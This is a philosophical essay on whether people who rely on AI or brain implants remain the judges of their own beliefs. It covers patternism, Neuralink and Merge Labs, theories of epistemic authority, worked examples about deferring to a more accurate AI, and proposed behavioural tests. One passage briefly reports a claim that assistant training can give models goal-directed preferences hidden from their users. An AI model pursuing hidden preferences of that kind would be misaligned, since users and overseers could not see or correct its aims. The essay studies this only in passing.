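Schneider says that Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and many other advocates of radical enhancement hold *patternism*, a version of the second theory on which a person is the pattern of computation her brain carries out. She tests it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but he finds himself still in the scanner and still ill, while the android takes over his legal identity. The two have the same pattern, but they can't both be Jake, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers also requiring that a person trace a continuous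 path through space and time. That gives the right answer about Jake, but it also means that nobody can survive by uploading.

This is a good argument against copying, but it is weaker against gradual replacement, which is closer to what a merger by implants would involve. Suppose surgeons replaced Ruth's neurons one at a time, over twenty years, with chips that did the same job. There would never be a second Ruth, and her path through space would have no gap. Kurzweil notes that something similar already happens, since neurons replace all their molecules within a month. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

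Schneider can reply that small steps may still add up to a fatal change. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Artificial You* observes that patternism, even with the continuity requirement, draws no principled line between uploading and the gradual, minor enhancements that people would presumably survive. An optimist may conclude that gradual replacement is safe however far it goes, but it could equally mean that nobody would know when they had gone too far.

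*Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be "Suicide for the mind"* summarises a newspaper piece in which Schneider asks where the self ends and the AI begins if someone gradually offloads mental tasks to an implant. She uses a Greg Egan story in which people receive a "jewel" at birth that learns to imitate their thoughts, and she doubts that the jewel could ever be the person. That seems right, but the jewel develops alongside a working brain. This makes it another copy, so the story doesn't tell us much about gradual replacement.

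Kurzweil's comparison also has a gap. New molecules in a neuron do the same work as the old ones, but people would presumably want AI parts that worked better. If a chip in Ruth's head settled job offers by a method she had never used, her pattern would have changed, which should especially worry a patternist. Education changes people's patterns too, and we don't say that it kills them. I know of no theory that specifies how much change is too much, and nobody has yet tested this by replacing part of a human mind.

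These theories give little support to the claim that removing Leggett's device ended a person. Her brain and her memories of the device remained, which is why she could miss it. On the no-self view, there was no person to end. The claim is an odd one for Gilbert to make, since he strongly questions whether there is a self. Leggett seems to have lost a way of living and a self she could trust, which is a serious harm even if no person ceased to exist.

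### What the companies have built

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, was the first patient to receive Neuralink's brain implant, and has used it since January 2024 to move a cursor by thought. *The Merge* (2026), Ashlee Vance's profile of him in LIFE magazine, describes electrodes that read signals from his motor cortex so that a computer can act on them. The profile overstates this when it presents him as having AI "fused right into his brain".

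Neuralink announced 21 participants in January 2026 and had more than 30 by November. In October it reported that, by its own measurements, it had decoded brain signals at a record 11.32 bits per second. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). In November the US Food and Drug Administration gave the company permission for a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible. Permission for a trial isn't approval of the implant, as Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

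Musk's forecasts go well beyond this. At the end of 2025 he said that Neuralink would begin high-volume production and fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Newsmax's *Musk: Neuralink Plans High-Volume Brain-Implant Production in 2026* (2025). The reported number of participants rose by only about ten between January and November. In October 2026 he predicted that the implant would outpace the fastest human speech and typing within a few years, but the company has published no date or figure for that.

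One Neuralink prototype does connect an implant to a chatbot. In October 2026, engineers spent 72 hours with a participant who had lost his speech. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that he can now think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. An agent running on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, then carries out the task on his computer. This is a large gain for someone who can't speak, but he is giving an instruction, as Ruth does when she types, and he can inspect the agent's work on a screen.

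Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, has announced more ambitious plans. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others, according to Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026). At launch, it planned to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes, and to combine biology, devices and AI to maximise human abilities.

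Infobae also reports that OpenAI sees the main difficulty as getting an AI model to reconstruct what a person intended from noisy brain signals without inventing it. The person may not notice when the model fails. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on consent to brain implants, describes interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine people who had used brain-computer interfaces. They tended to blame themselves when the machine produced a wrong command, and one got cross with himself for not concentrating. If people blame themselves for a decoder's errors, they might also mistake its plausible guess for what they had meant to say.

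Inc. Russia reports that Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound to send information to neurons as well as receive it. Leggett could look at her red light and decide what to do about it, but someone who received information directly might just find herself believing something. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a similar case, in which Mr Truetemp has an implant that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature without his knowing why.

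## What makes a judgement one's own when it rests on another's word?

Mr Truetemp can't say why he believes what he does about the temperature, and most people are in much the same position about most of their beliefs. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all, and he may be unable to understand some of it. For example, he believes that relativity is correct, but after struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he suspects he could never follow the case for it.

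*Epistemic dependence is* believing something because someone else knows it to be true, without having the evidence oneself. Hardwig thinks such a belief can be rational. If Ruth has good reasons to think that an actuary has good reasons for preferring one pension, then she has good reasons to prefer it too, even if she couldn't follow his calculations. Denying this has the odd result that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each of them can check a smaller share of what it knows.

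Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting its data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the whole team knows the result.

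So independence can't mean self-sufficiency. Hardwig regards Kant's maxim of thinking for oneself as a romantic ideal, and he expects that anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. People can still choose some subjects to work through themselves. On the rest, Hardwig thinks a rational layperson defers to experts. The layperson may raise objections, but the expert judges their merit, because only the expert fully understands the methods. In Hardwig's view, even a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up on the illness and diagnose himself.

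That is a lot to give up, but Hardwig allows important exceptions. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Spotting these things doesn't take medical training. Someone who relies on an expert therefore still has to make some judgements, though more about the expert than about the question.

### Autonomy without self-sufficiency

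*Epistemic autonomy* means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons, and philosophers disagree about what this takes. *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* quotes Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposed ideal, a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker doesn't recommend this to human beings, who would know far less if they tried it. Sandy Goldberg's definition is easier to satisfy. His autonomous person decides on the basis of reasons she has, appreciates their significance, and could explain how they bear on the question. These reasons can presumably include reasons to trust someone else's word.

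Tanesini treats autonomy as answerability, the ability to form, revise and keep one's beliefs responsibly in light of one's own reasons. She thinks people can fail at this by having too little autonomy, as servile people do, or a kind of irresponsible excess of it, as arrogant people do. On this view, someone who refuses on principle to listen to an AI isn't a good example of independence either.

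Linda Zagzebski starts from self-trust. Everyone has to trust their own faculties, because any argument that they are reliable would have to use them. If a person uses her faculties as carefully as she can and concludes that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes, then her own judgement supports deferring. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says she wants to show that belief on authority, including the authority of the Catholic Church, can be justified even for people who accept the modern value of autonomy. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI system could presumably be one.

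The review also describes a feature of authority called content-independence. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person deferring to it would have had a reason to believe the opposite. On her evening with the offer letter, Ruth would have accepted the opposite advice just as readily, but so would a patient who takes a good doctor's word. However, Ruth had not already judged that the AI was better than she is at this sort of question. She also explains her choice to her sister by reciting the four reasons, when her actual reason was that the AI recommended the job.

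### What Mr Truetemp is missing

Lehrer's character Truetemp hasn't judged his source either. Without telling him, a surgeon implants a tiny thermometer in his head, joined to a computer that generates thoughts about the temperature. When it occurs to Truetemp that the temperature is, say, 104 degrees, he accepts the thought and is right, but he has never wondered where such thoughts come from or checked one against a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, although his beliefs about it are extremely reliable. If so, the users of an AI system that is right 99 per cent of the time could still lack knowledge.

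Some philosophers say that Truetemp does know. A small child who sees a dog knows that it is there, even though she has no opinion about whether her eyes are reliable. It is hard to say why the implant should be held to a higher standard than eyesight, unless it matters how a person acquired the ability.

Carter (2022), in *Autonomous Knowledge*, uses a series of variations on Truetemp to argue that knowledge requires autonomous belief. Tweedt explains in a review of the book, also titled *Autonomous knowledge*, that the belief must come about through the person and not be compelled by an external device. Carter's condition depends on a belief's history, so two people could be in the same state of mind but only one would have an autonomous belief, because a device had put the other in that state. Critics doubt that he has shown that knowledge needs this extra condition.

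No chatbot compels belief in this way, since Ruth can read a sentence and refuse to believe it. Carter's argument applies more directly to the devices that Merge Labs hopes to build, which might send information straight to a person's neurons.

Duncan Pritchard's account applies to ordinary tools too. He thinks a person's knowledge has to come from her *cognitive character*, the integrated abilities she uses to find things out, so that she deserves a good part of the credit for being right. Truetemp's implant isn't part of his cognitive character, because he doesn't know it exists. A tool could become part of someone's character if she learned how to use it and when to doubt it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) quotes a paper in which Pritchard and his co-authors ask what reason schools have, apart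 from tradition, for not developing cognitive character with technology.

Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias are less hopeful about generative AI. They think it tends to substitute for the learner, whereas a good tool would complement her, and that it could take away all her credit. This seems right about a student who hands in a chatbot's essay. But credit can't be all that matters, because someone who asks a stranger the way to the station then knows where it is, even though most of the credit belongs to the stranger.

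Suppose Truetemp finds out about the implant and spends a month comparing his thoughts with a thermometer. The device works as before, and the thoughts still simply occur to him. But now he has a reason to accept them, and he can explain it. On Goldberg's definition, and probably on Pritchard's account, this makes a large difference. Ruth did the same kind of testing when she spent a year checking pension figures.

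### Trust that has stopped asking

After his month of checking, Truetemp would presumably put the thermometer away. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that to stop checking in this way is one form of trust, an attitude of not questioning what a source delivers on some subject. The person is disposed to accept each answer immediately and to dismiss doubts about accepting it, though strong enough reasons can still overcome this disposition. An experienced climber who trusts her rope, for example, no longer thinks about it and is free to concentrate on the climb.

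Nguyen considers this attitude risky but indispensable, because nobody has time to keep reopening every question. He compares it with making a plan. Someone who decided this morning to cook a stir-fry doesn't reconsider dinner in the shop. Similarly, we often remember a conclusion we reached years ago but forget the evidence for it. When we trust another person's word, we are in the same position, except that the reasoning was someone else's.

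A person can trust in this way with or without good grounds. The climber may have inspected her rope, whereas Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father gives him without having any grounds for trusting him. Both trust, so we can't tell from trust alone who is autonomous. We also need to know how each came to trust and what would make them stop.

General scepticism about a source doesn't show that a person judges independently of it either. Nguyen imagines Esi, a psychologist who studies the failures of human memory and worries that her own is no better. She still trusts her memory if she never questions what she remembers about breakfast. Ruth could likewise read about chatbot errors every week, agree that AI is unreliable, and still accept every answer she gets.

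Trust doesn't always follow the evidence. Nervous climbers often know that modern ropes don't break, and still can't stop worrying. Nguyen describes a training method in which they jump off the wall repeatedly until they are bored. Repetition gives them a trust that evidence alone couldn't. Their trust is well founded, because each fall tests whether the rope will hold them. With AI, repetition may produce more trust than the evidence supports. Someone who has had two hundred good answers about recipes and spreadsheets may trust an answer about a lump in her neck just as easily.

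### Should an expert's verdict replace one's own reasons?

Suppose Ruth does have good grounds for trusting a source, but may also have her own opinion on the question. It isn't obvious what she should do with that opinion. *Preemption* is the view that an authority's verdict should replace her own reasons rather than be added to them. Zagzebski adapts it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A driver in a hurry who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh her hurry against the law. Thomas Grundmann defends a version for laypeople and experts, in a passage that *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes critically. He thinks that once we learn what an authority believes, we should stop using our own reasoning as evidence either way.

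The best-known argument for deferring fully to an authority is about track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's version before criticising it. Raz imagines someone who is wrong more often than an authority. She forms her own opinion, then gives the authority's opinion some extra weight, but sometimes still overrules it. Raz argues that she does as well as the authority when she follows it and no better than usual when she doesn't, so she would do best never to overrule it. Zagzebski adds experiments with a light that flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest. Rats always predict green, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People predict green only about 75 per cent of the time, and if their guesses don't track the actual sequence, they are right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

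Lackey thinks preemption leaves people defenceless against bad authorities. If a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, then on this view his word replaces everything she knows to the contrary. Zagzebski replies that a patient whose doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour should conclude that the doctor isn't an authority, because she is surer about the pills than about the doctor. Lackey answers that the patient can see that the advice is outrageous only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, which looks like weighing evidence. Zagzebski's reply also doesn't help someone who grew up in a cult and learned most of what she knows from its leaders.

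Lackey has another worry that applies to anyone who defers for years. Such a person has had no need to collect evidence or listen to opposing views, so if she loses faith in her authority, she will have very little to fall back on.

As for track records, Lackey points out that someone who never overrules an authority need not be preempting. They could be treating its verdict as evidence so strong that it always wins. Lackey also claims that people would do even better if they followed an authority except when they were certain it was wrong, but that depends on the person, since cranks are often certain. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption against Lackey, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority in only a limited range of cases. Hexsel argues that this version doesn't put people at the mercy of predatory authorities. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey also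 denies that people should always add an expert's reasons to their own or always replace their own with the expert's. If Ruth got her opinion from an article that the expert wrote, she would count the same evidence twice by adding the expert's reasons to her own.

### When the AI is right more often than the user

To see what each side has right, suppose Ruth and an AI each answer 100 yes/no questions about pensions. She is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. On average, both will be right on 63 questions (0.7 × 0.9) and both wrong on 3 (0.3 × 0.1). Only the AI will be right on 27, and only Ruth on 7.

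Ruth and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those, or about 79 per cent. So Raz is right at least that Ruth should go with the AI when they disagree. If she overruled it in a random half of these cases, she would get 80 answers right instead of 90. On the other 66 questions they agree, and their shared answer is right 63 times, or about 95 per cent.

Ruth's own opinion never changes which answer she should give, but she can use it to judge how far to trust that answer. About one in 22 of the AI's answers is wrong when she agrees with it, compared with about one in five when she doesn't. Suppose a human adviser who is never wrong can check 34 answers for her. If she sends him the 34 on which she and the AI disagree, he will catch seven of the AI's ten mistakes, compared with three or four on average if she picks 34 at random.

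Preemption seems to discard this information, because if Ruth sets her own reasoning aside, she has to treat all 100 answers as 90 per cent reliable. Jäger (2016) raises a related objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, that preemption has problematic results when a person and an authority already agree. Here Ruth's agreement ought to raise her confidence from 90 to 95 per cent, but under preemption she may not count it.

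Weighing the evidence gives the right figures. The odds that the AI's answer is right are 9 to 1, and the odds for Ruth's are 7 to 3. When they agree, she can multiply the two, which gives 21 to 1. When they disagree, she divides the AI's odds by her own and gets 27 to 7 in favour of the AI's answer. The weighing favours the AI in every disagreement because its evidence is stronger, as Lackey suggested. A defender of preemption could reply that Ruth may use her opinion to judge how reliable the AI is on this occasion, so long as she doesn't use it as evidence about pensions. Preemption would then give the right figures too, but there would be little practical difference between the two views.

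This works only if Ruth forms her opinion before she sees the AI's. If she reads the AI's answer first and adopts it, they agree on all 100 questions and she learns nothing from the agreement. She still gets 90 right, so she can't tell from her results that anything is missing. Suppose instead that she reads the AI's answer first but switches to it in only half the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, whether or not the AI is right. Their shared answers are then right about 92 per cent of the time instead of 95, though agreeing may feel just as reassuring.

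The example also assumes that Ruth is equally good at every question. But she is a pharmacist, and on questions about drug interactions she might be right 95 per cent of the time. If the AI is still right 90 per cent of the time, she will be right in about 68 per cent of their disagreements and should overrule it. This supports Lackey's policy of deferring with exceptions, provided Ruth can tell which questions are the exceptions.

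If the errors aren't independent, the lesson can even be reversed. Suppose the AI goes wrong only on questions that Ruth also gets wrong, perhaps because they have both picked up the same popular mistakes. Then the AI is right every time they disagree. They agree on 80 questions and are right about 70 of them, or 87.5 per cent, so she should worry more when they agree. (Errors that an AI spreads across many users raise a separate problem.)

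### How an AI differs from a human expert

In practice Ruth won't know any of these percentages. With human experts she has rough substitutes, but these work less well for an AI.

One substitute is that other people keep watch on experts. Hardwig thinks a biased expert does limited harm among peers, who can test his arguments and will detect the bias. Ruth can ask her doctor's colleagues for a second opinion, and the doctor could lose the licence to practise. Some philosophers define trust partly by this kind of relationship. Nguyen cites Karen Jones, who thinks a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason not to let that person down. It is doubtful that a chatbot does this, and probably nobody at the company that runs it knows that Ruth asked it anything. The company may be liable for its product, but no person has vouched for this particular answer.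 Relying on an AI can still be rational, as it is for climbers to trust ropes, but Ruth needs other reasons for doing so, such as the AI's track record.

But a single figure for that record could mislead her. Suppose an AI is right 98 per cent of the time on three quarters of the questions Ruth asks and 66 per cent of the time on the rest. Its overall score is 90 per cent. If she is right 70 per cent of the time on that last quarter, she should trust herself over the AI there, but she couldn't tell that from the overall score. Human experts have uneven records too, but their job titles give some indication of where they are reliable. A cardiologist will usually send a patient with a rash to someone else, while a chatbot will often try to answer questions about both hearts and rashes.

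AI also has an advantage here. Researchers can put thousands of test questions to the same model, far more than a doctor would agree to answer, so in principle they could work out its record topic by topic. But that record might not stay accurate. Nguyen warns that search engines can change without their users knowing, and that the people who build a complex system may not fully understand it. If a company replaces the model behind Ruth's assistant, earlier test results may not help her much in judging its answers.

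Lackey's solution is for everyone to treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and then reach their own verdict. An adviser has to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely on a competent colleague's word. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is correct, but she can't explain the test results or respond if he challenges it. Ruth is in the same position when she tells her sister that the chatbot picked this pension. The chatbot may look like a much better adviser than Matilda, since it will keep answering questions for as long as Ruth likes.

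This is a real benefit, but it undermines another of Lackey's suggestions. She says that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains things clearly, listens well and takes their concerns seriously. In a person, these qualities are at least weak evidence of competence, because it is hard to explain a subject clearly without understanding it. But a language model can explain a wrong answer clearly, patiently and attentively. If Ruth chooses her adviser by its manner, she may trust the AI most on subjects where she would struggle to catch its mistakes.

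On some questions, advisers have no track record. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's point that we identify experts most easily when we have an independent way to check who gets things right, and that we have none for morality. Ruth has no such check on whether a life without patients would suit her. Nobody has scored an AI on that question, so she has no figure like 90 per cent to set against her own judgement. The AI could still be a useful adviser in Lackey's sense. When it pointed out that she would never see a patient again, it gave her a reason she could weigh for herself without knowing how often it is right.

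## Under what conditions does a person who relies on AI remain the judge?

Ruth could weigh the point about patients for herself even though an AI had raised it. Some defenders of close work with AI think people can weigh nearly everything a machine produces in this way. In *Cyborgism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kees and Janus (2023) wanted AI safety researchers to steer language models as if the models were part of their own cognition. They thought such "cyborgs" could avoid the dangers of handing work to autonomous AI, because the human would be "the only one steering".

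Kees and Janus had in mind base models, which continue a piece of text and haven't had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. A base model easily drifts off topic. They see this as an advantage because a model with no preferences about where the text goes won't compete with the user's preferences. Their main example of a suitable tool, Loom, shows several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user follows one branch, prunes the others, and can go back to an earlier fork. They contrast Loom with a "genie", an AI that carries out an order on its own.

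Suppose Ruth writes to the drug company in Loom and chooses one of four continuations at each of ten points. She is choosing between more than a million possible letters (4^10), so the letter could closely reflect her wishes even if she hasn't typed a word of it. We therefore can't tell who did the judging from how much of the text a machine wrote. But she can choose only from what the model offers. If every continuation is written as though she will accept the job, none of those letters will be a refusal, and to remain the judge she would have to notice that this option was missing.

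Kees and Janus see "a significant risk" that people will build systems in which the human isn't the source of agency, partly because nobody has defined agency precisely enough. When a reader asked how to tell whether a person retains control, Kees replied that answering this seemed critical. Kees and Janus also point out that a missile is more accurate if it can correct its own course, and that AI users will likewise be tempted to hand over some control. They think the training behind ordinary assistants makes a model more goal-directed, with preferences its users can't see. If so, their argument doesn't fully apply to the chatbot on Ruth's phone.

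Some later essays accept that people and AI are merging and argue about the terms. Fair Observer's *Quantum Partners* (2026) defends "entanglement" with AI, provided it complements people rather than replacing them. Bownds (2025), in *What are humans for?*, claims that AI is already fusing with us because it shapes our attention, edits our language and nudges our choices. But a newspaper editor does all of this to a columnist, who can still reject the edits. *The Human–AI “Merger” Already Happened* treats the merger as a continuation of what earlier language technologies did, and proposes measuring signs of it, such as people considering fewer alternative hypotheses. That would be worth measuring in Loom, where Ruth could easily overlook an alternative that never appeared.

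### When has someone offloaded a belief?

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, try to identify the point at which a person hands over more than the legwork. *Belief offloading* means letting an AI system form, maintain or revise one's beliefs. They give three conditions for it:

- *Dependence*: the AI's output is a non-trivial cause of the person's coming to believe something.
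- *Commitment*: she goes on to reason from the belief or act on it.
- *Sustained conformity*: her later reasoning and actions stay in line with what the AI originally told her.

Guingrich and colleagues describe a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot which grocery shop to use. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket, and he keeps shopping there until other people think of him as rather posh and he starts to agree. Months later a friend points out that ALDI is cheaper and that most of their friends shop there. He might well have chosen ALDI if he had consulted his own beliefs. Another user asks for a nearby shop with good prices and products. The chatbot replies that Waitrose is nearest and has a better reputation for quality, but that ALDI is cheaper and only slightly farther away. He picks ALDI. Guingrich and colleagues count this as mere cognitive offloading, because he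 still made the decision.

The two men also asked different questions, which seems to explain much of the difference between them. The second told the chatbot what he wanted from a shop, while the first let it decide what to look for as well as give the answer.

Taken literally, the three conditions also cover people who judge well. Ruth came to believe that losing her patients would be a serious cost because the AI mentioned it. She turned down the job partly for that reason, and she will presumably still believe it next year. So she satisfies all three, even though she thought about it for two days. Guingrich and colleagues could call this "assisted" belief offloading, in which the user questions and refines the reasons an AI provides. They distinguish it from an "automated" kind, in which she adopts a settled conclusion at face value. Only the automated kind resembles fusion. They also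 describe *delegation*, in which a person tells the AI "research this; I'll decide". If someone really does evaluate the reasons, it is hard to see how assisted offloading differs from delegation. (They are also unclear about whether offloading requires all three conditions or only the first two.)

### Five conditions and their tests

Together, these writers and others suggest five conditions for remaining the judge. We can test each one by looking at what a person does, without asking how independent she feels.

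1. She sets the question and the standard for a good answer. Kees and Janus require this when they say that human preferences must coordinate the whole process. As a test, Ruth could write down what she is deciding, and what would count for and against it, before she opens the chat. Someone could later compare her note with the grounds she gives for her decision. She may have changed her mind about what matters, but she should be able to explain why.
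2. She can tell good output from bad, as anyone pruning branches in Loom must. The test is *discrimination*, which is how much more often she follows the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones.
3. She can give reasons and answer for the result. For Guingrich and colleagues, to believe something is to take a stance for which one is answerable. The test is explanation. Ruth explains her decision with the chat closed, and then responds to an objection the AI never mentioned.
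4. She knows what came from the AI. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, emphasise "source monitoring", the processes by which people remember and evaluate where information came from. The test is attribution. Someone mixes points from Ruth's own notes with points from the chat and asks her to sort them.
5. She can revise her view, or carry on, without the AI. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, think it important that people can opt out of technology this pervasive. The test is *unaided performance*, or how well she does a task after the AI has gone.

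Two people can follow an AI equally often but differ in discrimination, which is the percentage of its right answers a person accepts minus the percentage of its wrong answers they accept. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and Ruth and a colleague each follow 90 of them. Ruth accepts 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. That is 90 per cent of each, so her discrimination is zero and she is not telling right answers from wrong ones. Her colleague accepts 88 right answers and 2 wrong ones, or 98 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so the colleague's discrimination is 78 percentage points.

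But a score of zero doesn't prove that someone isn't judging. If Ruth follows all 100 answers after a year of checking the source, she will also score zero. To test her judgement, we would have to replace the source with a less reliable one, or move to a topic it handles badly, and see whether she relies on it less.

People can easily give reasons they never weighed, and even fool themselves by doing so. On the evening with the offer letter, Ruth could recite four such reasons. The test therefore needs a new objection. Suppose the company now tells her that nobody in the role gets promoted for five years. If she still says the job is the better move for her career, and can't say why the news makes no difference, she probably wasn't relying on that reason.

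Guingrich and colleagues give an example of why attribution matters. Someone asks a chatbot to help word a complaint to his partner, and it adds that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate or immature. He may come to believe that his partner doesn't respect him, start an argument, and treat later incidents as further evidence. If he has forgotten that the idea came from a chatbot that had heard only his side, he won't know to discount it. But people often forget where they learned even things they know well, so failing this test is weaker evidence than failing the others.

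### Measuring amplification and delegation

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes four indices that measure some of the same things. H is the person's score on a task working alone, A is the AI's score alone, and T is their score together.

- The *Cognitive Amplification Index* is (T − M) / M, where M is the larger of H and A. It is positive only if the two together do better than either would alone.
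- The *Dependency Ratio* is A / T. Di Santi and Florida suggest that a value between 0.8 and 1 means the AI dominates.
- The *Human Reliance Index* is 1 − A / T. Despite its name, a higher value is supposed to mean a larger human contribution.
- The *Human Cognitive Drift Rate* is the change in H between two tests taken without the AI, divided by the time between them.

They illustrate these measures with an operator who diagnoses faults from sensor signals. The operator is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI 80 per cent, and the two together 92 per cent. The amplification index is (0.92 − 0.80) / 0.80, or 0.15, so the two do better together than the AI does alone. The dependency ratio is 0.80 / 0.92, or about 0.87, which leaves a human reliance index of 0.13. If the operator's unaided score falls from 70 to 64 per cent over six months, the drift rate is minus one percentage point a month.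 Nobody would notice this decline from the joint score if that stayed at 92 per cent.

The dependency ratio is a poor measure of dependence, though. Since nobody can score more than 100 per cent, an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time will produce a ratio of at least 0.8 whatever the person does. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time and never looks at the AI's answers would have a ratio of 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89, which counts as being dominated by the AI.

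The amplification index is a strict measure. When Ruth followed the AI on every pension question, her score rose from 70 to 90 per cent, but her index would be zero because the AI would have scored 90 without her. The drift rate seems the most useful of the four measures, and it comes from repeating the test of unaided performance.

Di Santi and Florida tried their indices on simulated agents, not people. In the first version, an agent that used the AI more or less submitted the AI's answer. Across 2,640 combinations of settings, the agent and the AI together never did better than the better of the two alone, even when using the AI didn't reduce the agent's skill. When they added a term that let human skill improve the assisted answer, 556 of 1,215 runs showed a gain. Both results follow largely from the assumptions, and Di Santi and Florida don't offer them as estimates of what happens to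 real users. But the simulation illustrates that preserving a person's skill won't improve the joint answer unless she uses that skill on it.

### Can someone meet the conditions and still not be judging?

The standards a person uses to check an AI may themselves come from an AI. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot what makes a good career move, and it lists growth, pay and future options. She adopts these as her standard, asks the chatbot about a particular job, and finds that its recommendation easily meets the standard. She can explain her decision and may even remember where the standard came from. Guingrich and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call "non-basic" offloading, in which someone accepts an AI's view of which news sources are reliable and then takes many beliefs from those sources without evaluating them.

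One reply is that nobody invents their own standards. Ruth's teachers taught her how to recognise a dangerous drug interaction, and she is still judging when she applies what she learned. But a bad standard in pharmacy makes patients ill, so people can find out that it is bad. An essay in VentureBeat recommends a similar check for work with AI, by regularly comparing it with external reality and with more than one point of view. A discrimination test would provide this check for pension questions. If Ruth's standard contains the same mistakes as the AI, she will accept the AI's wrong answers as readily as its right ones.

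The reply is weaker when there is nothing to check the answers against, as with the question of whether a life without patients would suit her. She could ask people who know her well, or look at what she wrote before she consulted the AI. Neither would settle the matter, and by then she may find the AI's standard so natural that she judges her old notes by it.

A person can also feel autonomous while depending on an AI. Guingrich and colleagues note that dependence concerns what caused a belief, so someone can be dependent without knowing it. *The Human–AI “Merger” Already Happened* assumes that people infer their own authorship after the fact. If so, feeling that one has decided something is poor evidence that one has, even when no AI is involved.

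This is a good reason to prefer tests of behaviour, but no test of Ruth alone could show what she would have concluded from different advice. Researchers could instead study a group, having an AI advise half its members to accept a certain job and the other half to refuse it. If people's verdicts match the advice they received, they were relying on it. That isn't necessarily fusion, because someone who thinks an authority's verdict should preempt her own reasons would do the same. But she would say she had taken the AI's word for it. People who had fused with the AI would present its reasons as their own, and those reasons would differ between the two halves.

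Another objection is that so much checking would cancel the benefit of using AI. Inspired Nonsense's *AI-Human Partnership* quotes a warning from Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research that people risk becoming "professional validators of a robot's opinions". If Ruth had to redo every pension calculation, she might as well not use the AI. But most of the conditions concern abilities, which she needn't use every time. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in 50, and a check takes £5 worth of her time and always finds any mistake. Checking is then worthwhile when a mistake would cost her more than £250, so she should check a pension transfer but not a bus timetable.

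Ruth can also use occasional checks to learn how reliable the source is, which is part of what Clark means by cognitive hygiene. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, she has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake in 30 randomly chosen answers. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, her chance is only 26 per cent. Spot checks can therefore detect a bad source with little effort, but they will often miss rare mistakes, which can still be serious.

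### Designing AI as part of the self

Gutoreva and colleagues want designers to treat the person and the AI as a single system in which each constrains the other, an arrangement they call *cognitive co-regulation*. They think it is a mistake to imagine the person supervising the AI from outside, mainly because AI influences people before any supervision begins. A recommendation system, for example, selects what a person sees, so it has already shaped her attention by the time she starts to deliberate. They borrow the term "System 0" for this kind of influence and acknowledge that nobody has directly validated either System 0 or their own framework.

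This is a serious point, and it applies to Ruth in Loom, who can't reject a continuation she never sees. But Gutoreva and colleagues end up with much the same division of labour as Kees and Janus, in which humans keep the goals, normative judgements and decisions that depend on values, while AI recognises patterns and integrates information rapidly. They also want systems to show where claims come from, communicate uncertainty and let users compare sources. All of this would be just as useful in a tool that wasn't part of anyone's self.

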